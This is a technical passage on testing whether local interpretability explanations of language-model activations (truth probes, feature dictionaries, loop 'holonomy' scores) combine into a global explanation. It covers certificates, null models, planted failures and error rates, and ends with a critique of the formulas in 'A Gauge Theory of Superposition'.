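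A control from the same paper makes a software error less likely. When every region had the same river-flow model, the norm was exactly zero, and random noise of about $10^{-8}$ in the outputs raised it only to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The reported accuracy of the electricity models is harder to accept because it is surprisingly high for models with so little information, and the code is available only on request.

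Even if the numbers are right, they do not show a gluing failure. No hour belongs to both winter and spring, so the "overlaps" are points chosen for the comparison, and at least one model has to extrapolate there. More importantly, no single model was fitted to all four seasons, so the global error is unknown.

SEAM does go further than measuring disagreement, by testing which revisions could remove it. Let $\omega$ be the vector of all differences on the overlaps, and let the matrix $B$ convert a permitted revision of the local models into the change it makes to $\omega$. Least squares finds the revision that leaves the smallest remainder,

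$$r = \omega - BB^{+}\omega,$$

where $B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $B$. If $r$ is not zero, no permitted revision removes the disagreement. In one test, three regions had the models $1.0\sin 2\pi x$, $1.5\sin 2\pi x$ and $0.7\sin 2\pi x$. Revising the predictions removed the disagreement, but revising hidden source terms could not, because these models had none. If the analyst may revise everything, the remainder is always zero. This is the same problem as with an explanation class that is too rich.

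### Proving that no global explanation exists

Anyone can check a global explanation that a search finds, but a failed search doesn't show that none exists, because a better search might succeed. The error of the best explanation found so far is only an upper bound on the global error, and showing a gluing failure requires a lower bound.

For linear explanations of a numerical quantity, least squares provides a lower bound. Let the matrix $X$ have one row $x_i$ per input, containing its activations and a 1 for the constant term, and let $\hat\beta$ be the coefficients that fit the correct values $y$ best. The residual $r = y - X\hat\beta$ is perpendicular to every column of $X$, so any other coefficients $\beta$ satisfy

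$$\|y - X\beta\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + \|X(\hat\beta - \beta)\|^2 \ge \|r\|^2.$$

Checking that the residual $r$ satisfies $X^\top r = 0$ is enough to prove that no linear explanation has a smaller squared error on these inputs.

A linear program does the same for the largest error. It minimises $\varepsilon$ subject to $|y_i - x_i\beta| \le \varepsilon$ for every input. The certificate is a set of weights $\lambda_i$ with $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i = 0$ and $\sum_i |\lambda_i| = 1$. For any $\beta$,

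$$\sum_i \lambda_i y_i = \sum_i \lambda_i (y_i - x_i\beta) \le \max_i |y_i - x_i\beta|.$$

The sum on the left is thus a lower bound on the largest error of every linear explanation, and with the best weights it equals the smallest value that this error can take. In the product example, weights of $1/4$ on English statements and French dialogue and $-1/4$ on the other two cells give a sum of 1, which is the bound already found. The linear program for the contextual fraction produces certificates in the same way.

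Certificates for truth probes are weaker. The experimenter can minimise the loss directly on the labelled test inputs, which gives a lower bound on the loss of any probe in the class on those inputs, regardless of how it was trained. In the running example, a loose limit on the weights would let a probe fit all 2,400 test inputs, so the bound would be close to zero. The bound becomes useful if the limit is tight or the registered class uses only a few dozen dimensions, but it still applies only to the loss.

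Circuit searches usually give only an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that one of its algorithms returns a circuit that stops being faithful if any single component is removed, but a smaller circuit made of other components may still exist. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for small sufficient circuits in models of animal nervous systems, describes its circuit sizes as "best-found, not proven minimal". Exhaustive search is possible only for toy models, such as one whose graph has 20 edges and therefore about a million subgraphs.

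It may seem obvious that finding a global explanation is harder than finding a local one. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, show that this depends on the model. They study sufficient sets of input features. A set is sufficient for one input if fixing those features guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take, and globally sufficient if this is true for every input. The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest such set:

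| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| ReLU network | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

No known algorithm solves every NP-complete or coNP-complete problem quickly, and most researchers believe that $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems are even harder. For networks and decision trees, the global search is therefore easier than the local one.

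A majority vote over five yes/no features shows why. If all five are "yes", any three of them guarantee the result, so this prediction has ten smallest explanations. A globally sufficient set must contain all five features, because each one decides the vote when the other four are evenly split. Bassan and colleagues prove that the minimal global set is always unique, but the number of minimal local sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. To find the global set, one can drop features one at a time, in any order, and use a verification program to check whether the remaining ones are still sufficient.

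These are worst-case results about exact explanations, and "local" here means a single input instead of a region. The uniqueness result doesn't carry over to circuits, since several different circuits can explain the same behaviour. But a similar computational difficulty arises with ablation, which replaces activations with fixed values. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) treats the corresponding problem for input features and proves that finding the smallest local set for a ReLU network is NP-complete even when the features outside the set take baseline values.

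Experimenters should therefore also check whether their local searches stopped too early. If they did, the local errors are too high, which makes the excess error too low. Stopping the global search too early makes the excess error too high.

### The cost of a switch

A critic could object that one can always build a global explanation by using the English probe on English text and the French probe on French text. This works whenever software can recognise the regions. In the last column of the results, a language detector is enough, because English and French together contain all inputs. If the detector misclassifies at most 1% of inputs in any cell, the rule's error is at most $4.5 + 1 = 5.5\%$.

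The objection is correct, but the rule is a larger explanation. A linear probe on these activations consists of 3,073 numbers, namely 3,072 weights and a constant. The rule needs two truth probes and a detector, which is also a linear probe, for a total of 9,219 numbers. Leaving out the detector would hide a third of the cost. Instead of a single error, the experimenter can report how the error changes with the size of the explanation. Under the geometric model above, the results would be roughly as follows:

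| Global explanation | Size | Global error |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | 3,073 | 31% |
| One direction, a separate constant for each language, and a detector | 6,147 | 31% |
| Two probes and a detector | 9,219 | At most 5.5% |

Separate constants do not help, because all cells have the same centre. The error falls only when each language has its own direction, so the two languages share little that a linear probe could use. In the product example, by contrast, the repair needs only one extra coefficient, for the term $lf$. Writing the same function as a switch would take two affine formulas and a rule for choosing between them, so the measured size also depends on the notation. The experimenter should fix the notation in advance and try compact alternatives before concluding that only a switch works.

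A switch can also describe the model accurately, since the model might process the two languages separately. To test this, one could take an English input and replace the part of its activations that the detector reads with values from French text. If the model switches between mechanisms, its answer should then follow the French explanation.

### Weak and strong claims

Many different probes may fit a region about equally well, but the experimenter usually tests only one per region. The failure of this selection can support two different claims:

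- The weak claim is that no explanation in the class matches the selected local explanations. For every $g$ in $G$, there is a cell where $g$ differs from one of the selected explanations on more than a share $\delta$ of the inputs.
- The strong claim is that no explanation in the class holds on all regions. For every $g$ in $G$, there is a cell where its error exceeds $\varepsilon$. No other choice of local explanations would then produce a global one.

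The weak claim can be true when the strong one is false. Suppose every local probe is wrong on 8% of the inputs in each of its cells, and one global probe is wrong on a different 8% in every cell. The global probe then differs from the local ones on 16% of inputs, so it fails to match them at $\delta = 10\%$, yet it explains every region within the tolerance. If the experimenter had selected this probe for all four regions, the selection would have combined trivially. Wang's four-state machine is another example, because a different explanation of its left region extends to the whole machine.

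Excess error measures the strong claim, because the search compares $g$ with the correct values and ignores the selected probes. It is also relevant to the weak claim, because any global probe has a cell where its error is at least $E_{\text{all}}$, while the selected local probes have an error of at most $\max_i E_i$ there. The global probe must therefore differ from them on at least a fraction $\Delta$ of that cell's inputs. For the last column of the results, this means that no probe in the class can match the selected ones on more than 73.5% of the inputs in every cell. This argument requires the true minimum for $E_{\text{all}}$. A search over circuits gives only an upper bound, so failing to combine two circuits proves neither claim.

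Disagreement can depend on the selection too. In the first column, other probes might fit the regions equally well and agree with their neighbours. To look for them, the experimenter can fit all local probes at once and minimise

$$\sum_i L_i(g_i) + \mu \sum_{(i,j)} Q_{ij},$$

where $L_i$ is the loss in region $i$, $Q_{ij}$ is the mean squared difference between two neighbouring probes' scores on their overlap, and $\mu$ sets the importance of agreement. This problem is convex for linear probes. If the new probes stay within the tolerance and agree on the test claims, the disagreement was a result of the first selection, and the global error of 15.5% now counts as evidence of a gluing failure.

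## Controls, sample size and what each result would show

Noise and limited data can produce holonomy and excess error even when one explanation fits every region. Before treating either as evidence of a real failure, the experimenter needs to know how large it would be from noise and limited data alone, and how large a real failure would have to be for the method to detect it.

### How noise imitates a failure

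Suppose 12 regions form a loop, each region has two directions, and the true holonomy is the identity, so every feature should return unchanged. Each of the 12 fitted transports is off by a random angle with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Rotations in a plane add up, so if the errors are independent, the loop drifts by a random angle with a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{12} \approx 17$ degrees. About a third of such loops would drift by more than 17 degrees, even though the true drift is zero. If every error were 5 degrees in the same direction, for instance because of a shared bias, the drift would be 60 degrees. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* proves that the drift can't exceed the sum of the individual errors.

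More directions make the problem worse, because each direction can rotate towards each of the others. Let $m$ be the average diagonal entry of the rotation matrix for one transport's error. If the errors are independent and favour no direction, the average trace of the loop shrinks by a factor of $m$ at each of its $L$ links. On the scale where a random rotation scores about 1, noise alone then gives a root-mean-square score of $\sqrt{1 - m^L}$. With an error of 5 degrees in the plane of every pair of directions, a 12-link loop scores about 0.21 for 2 directions, 0.52 for 8 and 0.87 for 32. At 32 directions, a model with no loop failure would therefore score nearly as high as a random rotation.

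Bootstrapping does not solve this. Holonomy is a distance, so it is never negative, and its bootstrap interval will usually exclude zero even when the true value is zero. More inputs help, but halving the sampling error of an alignment takes four times as many, because the error bound that Sevetlidis and Pavlidis derive falls with the square root of the number of inputs. The choice of inputs also matters. When they gave the two ends of each link separate sets of neighbouring inputs instead of a shared set, the score rose by 0.22 from almost zero.

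Another option is to drop transports that the data determine poorly. In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, this lowered the mean score from 0.55 to 0.46, which suggests that noise had inflated it. But it also removed 67 of the 84 loops, so the two means are taken over different sets of loops.

Excess error is also above zero in many harmless cases. The best global probe has to work in every cell, so apart from sampling noise it can't beat the best local probes, and any difference between cells makes it worse than them. For example, the difference between true and false claims in the geometric model from the truth-probe example could instead have a shared part of length 3.3 and a cell-specific part of length 2, so that the differences in any two cells point 50 degrees apart. Each local probe has to work in two cells, so its best direction lies midway between their two differences. The cell-specific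 parts partly cancel there, leaving a length of $2/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.2$. Together with the shared part, this separates true from false claims by $\sqrt{3.3^2 + 1.2^2} \approx 3.5$, for an error of $\Phi(-3.5/2) \approx 4.0\%$. The best global probe can use only the shared part, so its error is $\Phi(-3.3/2) \approx 4.9\%$. One probe works in every cell here, but the excess error would stay at about 0.9 points even with unlimited data. This is why the running example requires an excess of at least 5 points.

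### Null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They deliberately used a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the experiment with a BERT model whose weights are random. It reports apparent traces of sentiment in the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews, both with a correlation analysis and with a probe.

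The remedy is to run the complete analysis on null models, in which the effect is known to be absent. If $r$ of $B$ null runs give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is $(r+1)/(B+1)$. Twenty runs are therefore enough to reach 0.05, but not 0.01. Each null model rules out a different explanation:

| Null model | What the experimenter changes | What a clear difference from it rules out |
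|---|---|---|
| One true global explanation | Simulates activations for which one probe works everywhere, with realistic noise and the same sample sizes | Noise and small samples |
| Shuffled region labels | Assigns inputs to regions at random | An effect of splitting the data in any way at all |
| Shuffled input pairs | Matches each input in one region with a different input in the next | Transports that carry no information |
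| Random feature bases | Replaces each region's directions with random ones | Neighbouring regions whose features are unrelated |
| Untrained network | Resets all weights to random values | An effect of the texts or the architecture alone |
| Refits | Repeats each fit with new seeds or new training inputs | Ordinary variation between fits |

The simulation with one true global explanation matters most, because it is the only null model in which the no-failure hypothesis is true by construction. For truth probes, the experimenter can take the real activations and subtract from each the mean for its cell and truth value, which leaves only the noise. The experimenter then adds back one mean for all true claims and another for all false claims, using the same two means in every cell. The experimenter sets the distance between these means so that the local errors match the observed ones, and checks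 that one probe does stay within the tolerance. Because the noise still differs between cells, these simulations also show how much excess error is normal.

Shuffling the region labels is a weaker control. In the invented gluing failure with a global error of 31%, every shuffled region would contain a mixture of all four cells, so its own probe would do about as badly as the global one and the excess error would vanish. The excess with the original labels is 26.5 points, which is far higher, but so is the excess when neighbouring probes contradict each other. A difference from this null model therefore shows only that the regions differ in some way that matters to the probe.

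Holonomy should be lower for the real data than for the shuffled-pair and random-basis controls. Transports fitted to mismatched inputs are arbitrary, so their holonomy should be close to that of a random rotation. If the real value is no lower, the transports fitted to the real data are no better than arbitrary ones. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) links the activations of paraphrases, so the matching control would link those of unrelated sentences.

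A random-basis control shows only what score to expect when features in different regions are unrelated. Random directions in one region have no particular counterpart in the next, so the score should be close to 1. If a trained model scores 0.5, its features are therefore related across regions, and the measure detects this. But the 0.5 could come from a real loop failure or from noise in a model without one, and only the simulation with one true global explanation can distinguish the two. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* reports that its scores "respond strongly" to random bases, which is evidence that the measure works but not that features fail to return to themselves around a loop.

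An untrained network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn anything that can be inferred from the words alone. If the untrained network shows the same excess error as the trained model, training did not create the failure. If the error of its local probes exceeds the tolerance, there are no accurate local explanations to combine, and the control confirms only that the local explanations depend on training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing such artifacts "a low bar" and also suggests resetting only some layers or using partly trained checkpoints.

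Refits show how much two explanations of the same region differ. A feature dictionary can be refitted with just a new random seed. A linear probe with a convex loss and a limit on its weights comes out almost the same whatever the seed, so the experimenter has to refit it on a new sample of training claims.

The experimenter should compare the real result with the null runs instead of a theoretical chance level. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026), a study of brain recordings, shuffled the labels within each participant and reran the identical analysis. The average accuracy in 40 two-way tests within participants was 49.1%, a small bias that comparing the real result with 50% would have missed. One possible cause is that when the total number of each label is fixed, a label that is too common in the training data is too rare in the test data.

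### Planted failures

If a test finds no failure, that means little unless the same test finds failures that are known to exist. The product example is easy to build into synthetic activations. One coordinate contains the language $l$, another the format $f$, and a third $s \cdot lf$, where the experimenter chooses the strength $s$. Each coordinate also gets Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the probe has to recover the sign of $lf$. With $s = 0$, the English probe can read $f$ and is wrong on 2.3% of inputs, but no linear probe does better than chance in its worst cell. As $s$ grows, a global probe can read the product directly, and the failure fades:

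| Strength $s$ | Worst local error (%) | Global error (%) | Failure at a 10% tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 50.0 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 30.9 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 15.9 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 11.5 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 8.1 | No |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.3 | No |

These are the errors of the best possible probes. A more realistic test can use noise from the real model, obtained the same way as for the simulated null model.

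A planted failure can also be built into a working transformer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that builds a transformer from a program. The compiler turns operations on a single position into MLP layers and operations that move information between positions into attention layers, and it gives each variable its own dimensions in the activations. One compiled model calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Of its 14 dimensions, 12 encode the input and two contain the variables the program calculates.

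An experimenter could write a program that reads one token for the language and one for the format, brings both to the last position, and multiplies them in an MLP layer. Before that layer, the activations contain $l$ and $f$ but not their product, so linear probes for $lf$ have a gluing failure. After the layer, the product has its own dimension and one probe works everywhere. In the same model, the method should therefore find a failure before the MLP layer and none after it.

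Compiled models have no noise and keep every variable separate, which makes them much easier test cases than real models. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on them as "a minimum bar". They also compressed compiled models into fewer dimensions to make them more realistic. The letter-counting model worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model was nearly perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, apparently because it encoded positions differently. After compression, the program is no longer a reliable description of the model, so the experimenter has to check that the planted failure is still there.

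A more recent option is a small language model with known parts. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons but keeps at most 8 active per token, which pushes each neuron to specialise. Another language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to predict which texts would activate each one. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

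These neurons are a known global dictionary for the outputs of each MLP layer, so the model is a useful null case for feature dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's outputs, with the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. The learned feature closest to each true neuron's output vector had an average cosine similarity to it of only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. So even when a correct global dictionary exists, the usual methods do not fully recover it. English and French feature dictionaries could therefore fail to match simply because both are inaccurate.

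The model does not follow a known program, so the experimenter would still have to plant a gluing failure in it. The 35 published versions also share one random seed, so they can't show how much results vary between training runs.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

With null models and planted failures in hand, the experimenter can measure how reliable the method is:

1. Fix the whole analysis, including the thresholds and the rule for choosing a layer.
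2. Generate 200 data sets with one true global explanation and 200 with planted failures at each of several strengths, all with the sample sizes of the real experiment.
3. Mix them, so that whoever runs the analysis doesn't know which is which.
4. Count how many of each kind the analysis flags. The share of flagged null data sets is the false-alarm rate, and the share of flagged failures at a given strength is the detection rate.
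5. Analyse the real model, and report the weakest failure that the method finds at least 90% of the time.

If none of the 200 null data sets triggers an alarm, the false-alarm rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence.

The null data sets should include some that are close to the tolerance. At strength 0.7 in the synthetic example, the global probe has an error of 8.1% in every cell, so there is no failure. But with 600 test inputs per cell, its measured error exceeds the 10% tolerance in at least one of the four cells about one time in seven, if the cells vary independently. The experimenter could instead report a failure only when the 95% confidence interval for some cell lies entirely above 10%. False alarms then almost disappear, but the detection rate at strength 0.6 falls from nearly 100% to just over half. Reducing false alarms without missing more real failures requires more test inputs.

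### Estimating how often failures occur

A natural unit for the failure rate is one concept on one cover, such as truth on the cover of two languages and two formats, with the model, layer and explanation class fixed. A unit is eligible only if every local explanation holds and all neighbouring explanations agree. Otherwise the rate would mix gluing failures with bad probes and disagreements between neighbours. The experimenter should report how many units were excluded at each step, because a low failure rate is not very informative if most concepts never had working local explanations.

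If none of 60 independent eligible units has a failure, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 4.9%. This is the rate $p$ at which the probability of seeing no failures, $(1-p)^{60}$, falls to 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of units gives a quick approximation of the bound. Reducing the bound to 1% would take 299 units without a failure. If 3 of the 60 units fail, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%.

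These figures assume a perfect method. If it detects only half of all failures, zero in 60 leaves an upper bound of 9.7%. More generally, if the detection rate is $\delta$, the false-alarm rate is $\alpha$ and the share of flagged units is $q$, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{q - \alpha}{\delta - \alpha}.$$

If 6 of 60 units are flagged, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the corrected estimate of the true rate is 6.7%. If only 3 are flagged, the estimate is zero.

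Units are rarely independent. Sixty units might consist of 12 concepts, each tested on five covers. If results within a concept have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 units give about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 14%. If each concept always passes or fails on all five covers, there are effectively only 12 units and the bound is 22%. When no unit fails, this correlation can't be estimated from the data, so counting concepts is more cautious than counting units. For the same reason, a thousand units from one model give little information about how common failures are in other models.

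Testing many units also produces false alarms. With 60 units, no real failures and a false-alarm rate of 5% per unit, there is a 95% chance of at least one alarm. To claim that at least one gluing failure exists, a researcher could divide the 5% by 60. A unit would then need a p-value of at most about 0.00083, which requires at least 1,199 null runs per unit. It may be simpler to retest the flagged units on fresh claims.

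A researcher who wants a list of failures can accept a few false ones. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which tests whether groups of neurons have distinct roles, uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for this. The procedure sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $k\alpha/n$, and accepts the first $k$ results. On average, at most a share $\alpha$ of the accepted results are then false. The paper notes that this relies on independent experiments, which is another reason to avoid overlapping units. If the experimenter searches all 28 layers of a model and reports the one with the largest excess error, every null run also has to search all 28 layers and report its largest excess error.

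The tolerance also affects the count. A unit has a gluing failure only if the tolerance is at least as large as the worst local error but smaller than the global error. In the invented example, this window runs from 4.5% to 31%, and its width is the excess error. Many units are ineligible at a strict tolerance because their local probes fail, while almost every global probe passes at a loose one. Reporting every unit's window lets readers calculate the failure rate at any tolerance and see whether the registered value gives the highest rate.

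### Which conclusion each result permits

The clearest evidence against gluing failures would be finding none in a large number of independent, eligible units, using a method that reliably detects planted failures. For example, if a method with a 90% detection rate found no failures in 60 units, we could say with 95% confidence that at most 5.4% of such units have a failure large enough for the method to detect. Smaller failures could still be common, as could failures for other concepts or explanation classes.

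In this table, "excess error above the null" means that the excess error is larger than both the registered minimum and the excess error in 95% of simulations with one true global explanation.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| A local explanation exceeds the tolerance | None about gluing. The class is too small or the region too broad. |
| Local explanations hold, but neighbours disagree even after a joint refit | The local explanations contradict each other. This is not a gluing failure. |
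| Neighbours agree and one explanation holds everywhere | This unit has no gluing failure at this tolerance. |
| Neighbours agree, the global error exceeds the tolerance, but the excess error is not above the null | Inconclusive. Noise could explain the result. |
| Neighbours agree, the global error clearly exceeds the tolerance, the excess error is above the null, and the global search is exact | This unit has a gluing failure for this explanation class. |
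| The same, but the global search is approximate | A possible gluing failure. A better search might find a global explanation. |
| A gluing failure that also appears in the untrained network | The failure is real, but it comes from the texts or the architecture, not from training. |
| Holonomy below the random-basis control | Features are related across regions. Nothing follows about failures. |
| Holonomy above simulations with one true set of features | Features do not return unchanged under these transports. A global probe may still exist. |
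| No failures in many eligible units, low detection rate | Almost nothing. The method could have missed them. |
| No failures in many independent eligible units, high detection rate | Evidence against gluing failures. Detectable ones are rare among units of this kind. |

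## Tests of feature alignment across contexts in language models

In March 2026, Hossein Javidnia of Dublin City University published *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, the most extensive loop test on language models so far. He argues that the usual assumption of one feature dictionary per layer "can fail in structured, measurable ways". His measurements are stable, but they do not show a gluing failure, and the formula behind the main result appears to contain an error.

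### Clusters as regions

The main experiment uses Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the same model as the truth-probe example. Javidnia ran it on Wikipedia articles, web pages and program code, recorded the activations at layer 16 for every eighth token, and kept about 200,000 of them. A clustering algorithm sorted these into 128 clusters, which serve as the regions. Each cluster's local basis is the 32 directions, found with PCA, along which its activations vary most. The local explanation of an activation is its 32 coordinates in this basis, which replace the original 3,072.

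Clusters have no activations in common, so the study defines the overlap of clusters $u$ and $v$ as the activations whose two closest centres are those of $u$ and $v$. These activations lie near the border between the two clusters. The study links each cluster to the six with the nearest centres and requires at least 256 activations in an overlap. Of the 580 links, 192 produced a transport. The largest connected part of the graph has 90 clusters and 173 links, so it has $173 - 89 = 84$ independent loops.

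For each link, let $Z_u$ and $Z_v$ contain the coordinates of the shared activations in the two bases. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, predicts one from the other:

$$\hat T_{vu} = Z_v Z_u^\top (Z_u Z_u^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The transport $Q_{vu}$ is the orthogonal matrix closest to $\hat T_{vu}$.

The study also calculates a second translation, the proxy. The columns of $B_u$ and $B_v$ are the 32 directions of each cluster, and the proxy $P_{vu}$ is the orthogonal matrix closest to $B_v^\top B_u$. The proxy aligns only the directions themselves, whereas the transport aligns the coordinates of the activations in the overlap.

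### Jamming, shearing and holonomy

*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* measures three possible obstacles to a global explanation. One of them, jamming, occurs when a cluster uses more features at once than it has room for. Javidnia trained a separate dictionary of 256 features for each of 40 clusters, then divided the average number of active features by the number of dimensions that noticeably affect the model's next-token predictions. Both numbers are effective counts, in which $n$ equally strong entries count as $n$ and weak entries add little.

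The paper also proves a lower bound on how much features interfere. For $k$ unit vectors in $r$ dimensions, the squared inner products of all ordered pairs of distinct vectors sum to at least $k^2/r - k$. For three unit vectors in a plane, the bound is $9/2 - 3 = 1.5$, which vectors 120 degrees apart attain exactly. The bound was above zero in 35 of the 40 clusters. But Javidnia first projects the features onto $r$ dimensions, where $r$ is the effective number of dimensions. All 256 features could be perpendicular to one another in the full 3,072-dimensional space, so the bound guarantees interference only within the projection. Jamming also concerns one cluster at a time, so it doesn't show whether explanations of different clusters combine.

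Shearing measures how much the transport and the proxy differ on one link. With $k$ now standing for the 32 directions of a local basis,

$$D_{\text{shear}} = \frac{\|Q_{vu} - P_{vu}\|_F}{2\sqrt{k}}.$$

It is 0 if the two translations are identical and can't exceed 1. The average over the 173 links was 0.20 and the maximum was 0.37.

For holonomy, the study multiplies matrices around each loop and divides the product's distance from the identity by $\sqrt{2k}$, the scale on which a random rotation scores about 1. It does not multiply the transports themselves, however. It multiplies the edge defects $g_{vu} = P_{vu}^\top Q_{vu}$, which equal the identity when the transport and the proxy agree. The table shows the main results:

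| Model and layer | Loops | Median shearing | Mean holonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 4 | 24 | 0.262 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 8 | 76 | 0.214 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 12 | 101 | 0.162 | 0.430 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 16 | 84 | 0.206 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 20 | 85 | 0.208 | 0.607 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 24 | 80 | 0.225 | 0.588 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, layer 16 | 61 | 0.239 | 0.690 |
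| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 80 | 0.173 | 0.546 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 16, random bases | 84 | 0.644 | 1.002 |

If the score $D$ is taken at face value, a direction carried around a loop ends up with an average cosine similarity of $1 - D^2$ to the original direction. This similarity is 0.69 for Llama's average score at layer 16 and 0.52 for Qwen's.

The average for Llama at layer 16 hardly depends on the settings. It stayed between 0.537 and 0.582 when Javidnia changed the number of clusters, the number of directions or the number of neighbours per cluster. Runs with five random seeds, using the same activations and clusters, gave averages between 0.545 and 0.558. The only large change came from dropping the poorly determined links, which lowered the average to 0.456 on the 17 remaining loops.

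### Checks that would succeed for any model

*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* reports that its loop calculations are correct to about six decimal places. After choosing coordinates along a spanning tree, Javidnia compared the transport remaining on each link outside the tree with the holonomy of its loop, and the two matched. This match holds for any set of orthogonal matrices, including random ones, because it is the algebraic identity behind the spanning-tree method. The paper nevertheless presents it as evidence that holonomy is "not a coordinate artefact". The transports on the tree links also become the identity matrix for any set of orthogonal matrices. In the random-bases control, where the features have no meaning, they were as close to the identity matrix as in the real data.

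Finding no violations of the paper's two lower bounds is not evidence about the model, for the same reason. Both bounds are theorems, so a violation would mean there was a programming error.

In the random-bases control, Javidnia replaced each cluster's 32 directions with random ones and kept everything else the same. Mean holonomy rose from 0.554 to 1.002, with a maximum of 1.045, and median shearing rose from 0.206 to 0.644. Neighbouring clusters in the real data therefore have related bases, but their mean holonomy of 0.554 could still come from noise or bias in the method.

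The bootstrap does not settle this either, because it resamples the activations in each overlap but keeps the local bases fixed, so any error in the bases recurs in every repetition. Such errors could be large. A cluster contains about 1,560 activations on average, half the number of dimensions, so the weaker of its 32 directions may reflect the particular sample. Small overlaps also bias the shearing estimate upward. On one link, average shearing fell from 0.074 with 256 resampled activations to 0.040 with 2,736, yet the study accepts overlaps of 256.

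### Three problems in the formulas and tables

The paper doesn't list the following problems among its limitations, but readers can verify them from its printed definitions and results.

The most serious problem is that multiplying the edge defects around a loop combines rotations written in different coordinates, as if the first direction of every cluster were the same. Both $Q_{vu}$ and $P_{vu}$ translate the coordinates of $u$ into those of $v$, and the transpose $P_{vu}^\top$ translates back. The edge defect $g_{vu} = P_{vu}^\top Q_{vu}$ therefore starts and ends in $u$, so it is a rotation within one cluster rather than a step to the next.

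The result then depends on the signs of the PCA directions, which are arbitrary. Suppose four clusters form a loop, each has two directions, and each of the four defects is a rotation by 10 degrees. Their product is a rotation by 40 degrees, with a score of 0.48. Reversing the sign of one direction in a cluster turns the defect that starts there into a rotation by $-10$ degrees and leaves the other three unchanged. If the software reverses one direction in two of the four clusters, the product is the identity and the score is zero, even though the model, the texts and the subspaces are the same.

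The paper's proof that the score does not depend on coordinates assumes that a defect leads from $u$ to $v$, which is not true of the printed definition. A correct product is easy to write down. Because $Q = Pg$ on every link, the transports around a loop of $L$ links multiply to

$$P_L\, g_L \cdots P_2\, g_2\, P_1\, g_1,$$

and the printed formula leaves out the $P$ matrices. If the code follows the printed definition, the reported scores are not the holonomy of the transports. The code is public, so anyone can test this by reversing some signs and running it again. The stability of the averages across seeds is not a substitute for that test, since sign changes would raise some loops' scores and lower others'.

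The loop scores also seem to add little to the shearing scores. If the defects around a loop rotate in unrelated directions, the average diagonal entry of the product is multiplied by about $1 - 2D_{\text{shear}}^2$ at each link. With an average shearing of 0.20, loops of four links would score about 0.54 and loops of five links about 0.59, and the observed score of 0.554 lies between the two. Across the six layers of Llama in the table, mean holonomy and median shearing correlate at 0.95.

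The paper also makes a smaller error in stating that holonomy ranges from 0 to 1, when the true maximum is $\sqrt 2$. The paper's random-bases control reaches 1.045, but the error doesn't change any measurement.

Finally, two of the shearing results contradict each other. To show that the estimates are stable, the paper resamples the link between clusters 3 and 33 and reports average shearing between 0.693 and 0.707, but the maximum it reports over all links is 0.374. Perhaps the summary left this link out, or the program took the transport and the proxy from bases with different signs. Two unrelated orthogonal matrices score $1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.707$ on average, almost exactly the reported value. If the value is wrong, it also shows that a bootstrap can make an incorrect estimate look reliable, because the value varied by less than 0.01 between repetitions.

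### The effect of keeping only 32 directions

Even a corrected loop score would not show that the clusters lack a global explanation. All clusters lie in the same activation space, so a shared set of coordinates always exists if the set is allowed to be large enough. The 90 connected clusters have 32 directions each, so a single list of 2,880 directions contains every local basis, and this is fewer than the 3,072 dimensions of the space. In these shared coordinates, an activation has the same description in every cluster, so its description cannot change around a loop.

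Shearing arises only because each cluster keeps just 32 of the 3,072 directions. If two neighbours keep the same 32-dimensional subspace, then $B_v = B_u R$ for some orthogonal matrix $R$, and the coordinates satisfy $Z_v = R^\top Z_u$. The transport and the proxy both equal $R^\top$, so shearing is zero for any activations. If every cluster kept all 3,072 directions, shearing would be zero on every link.

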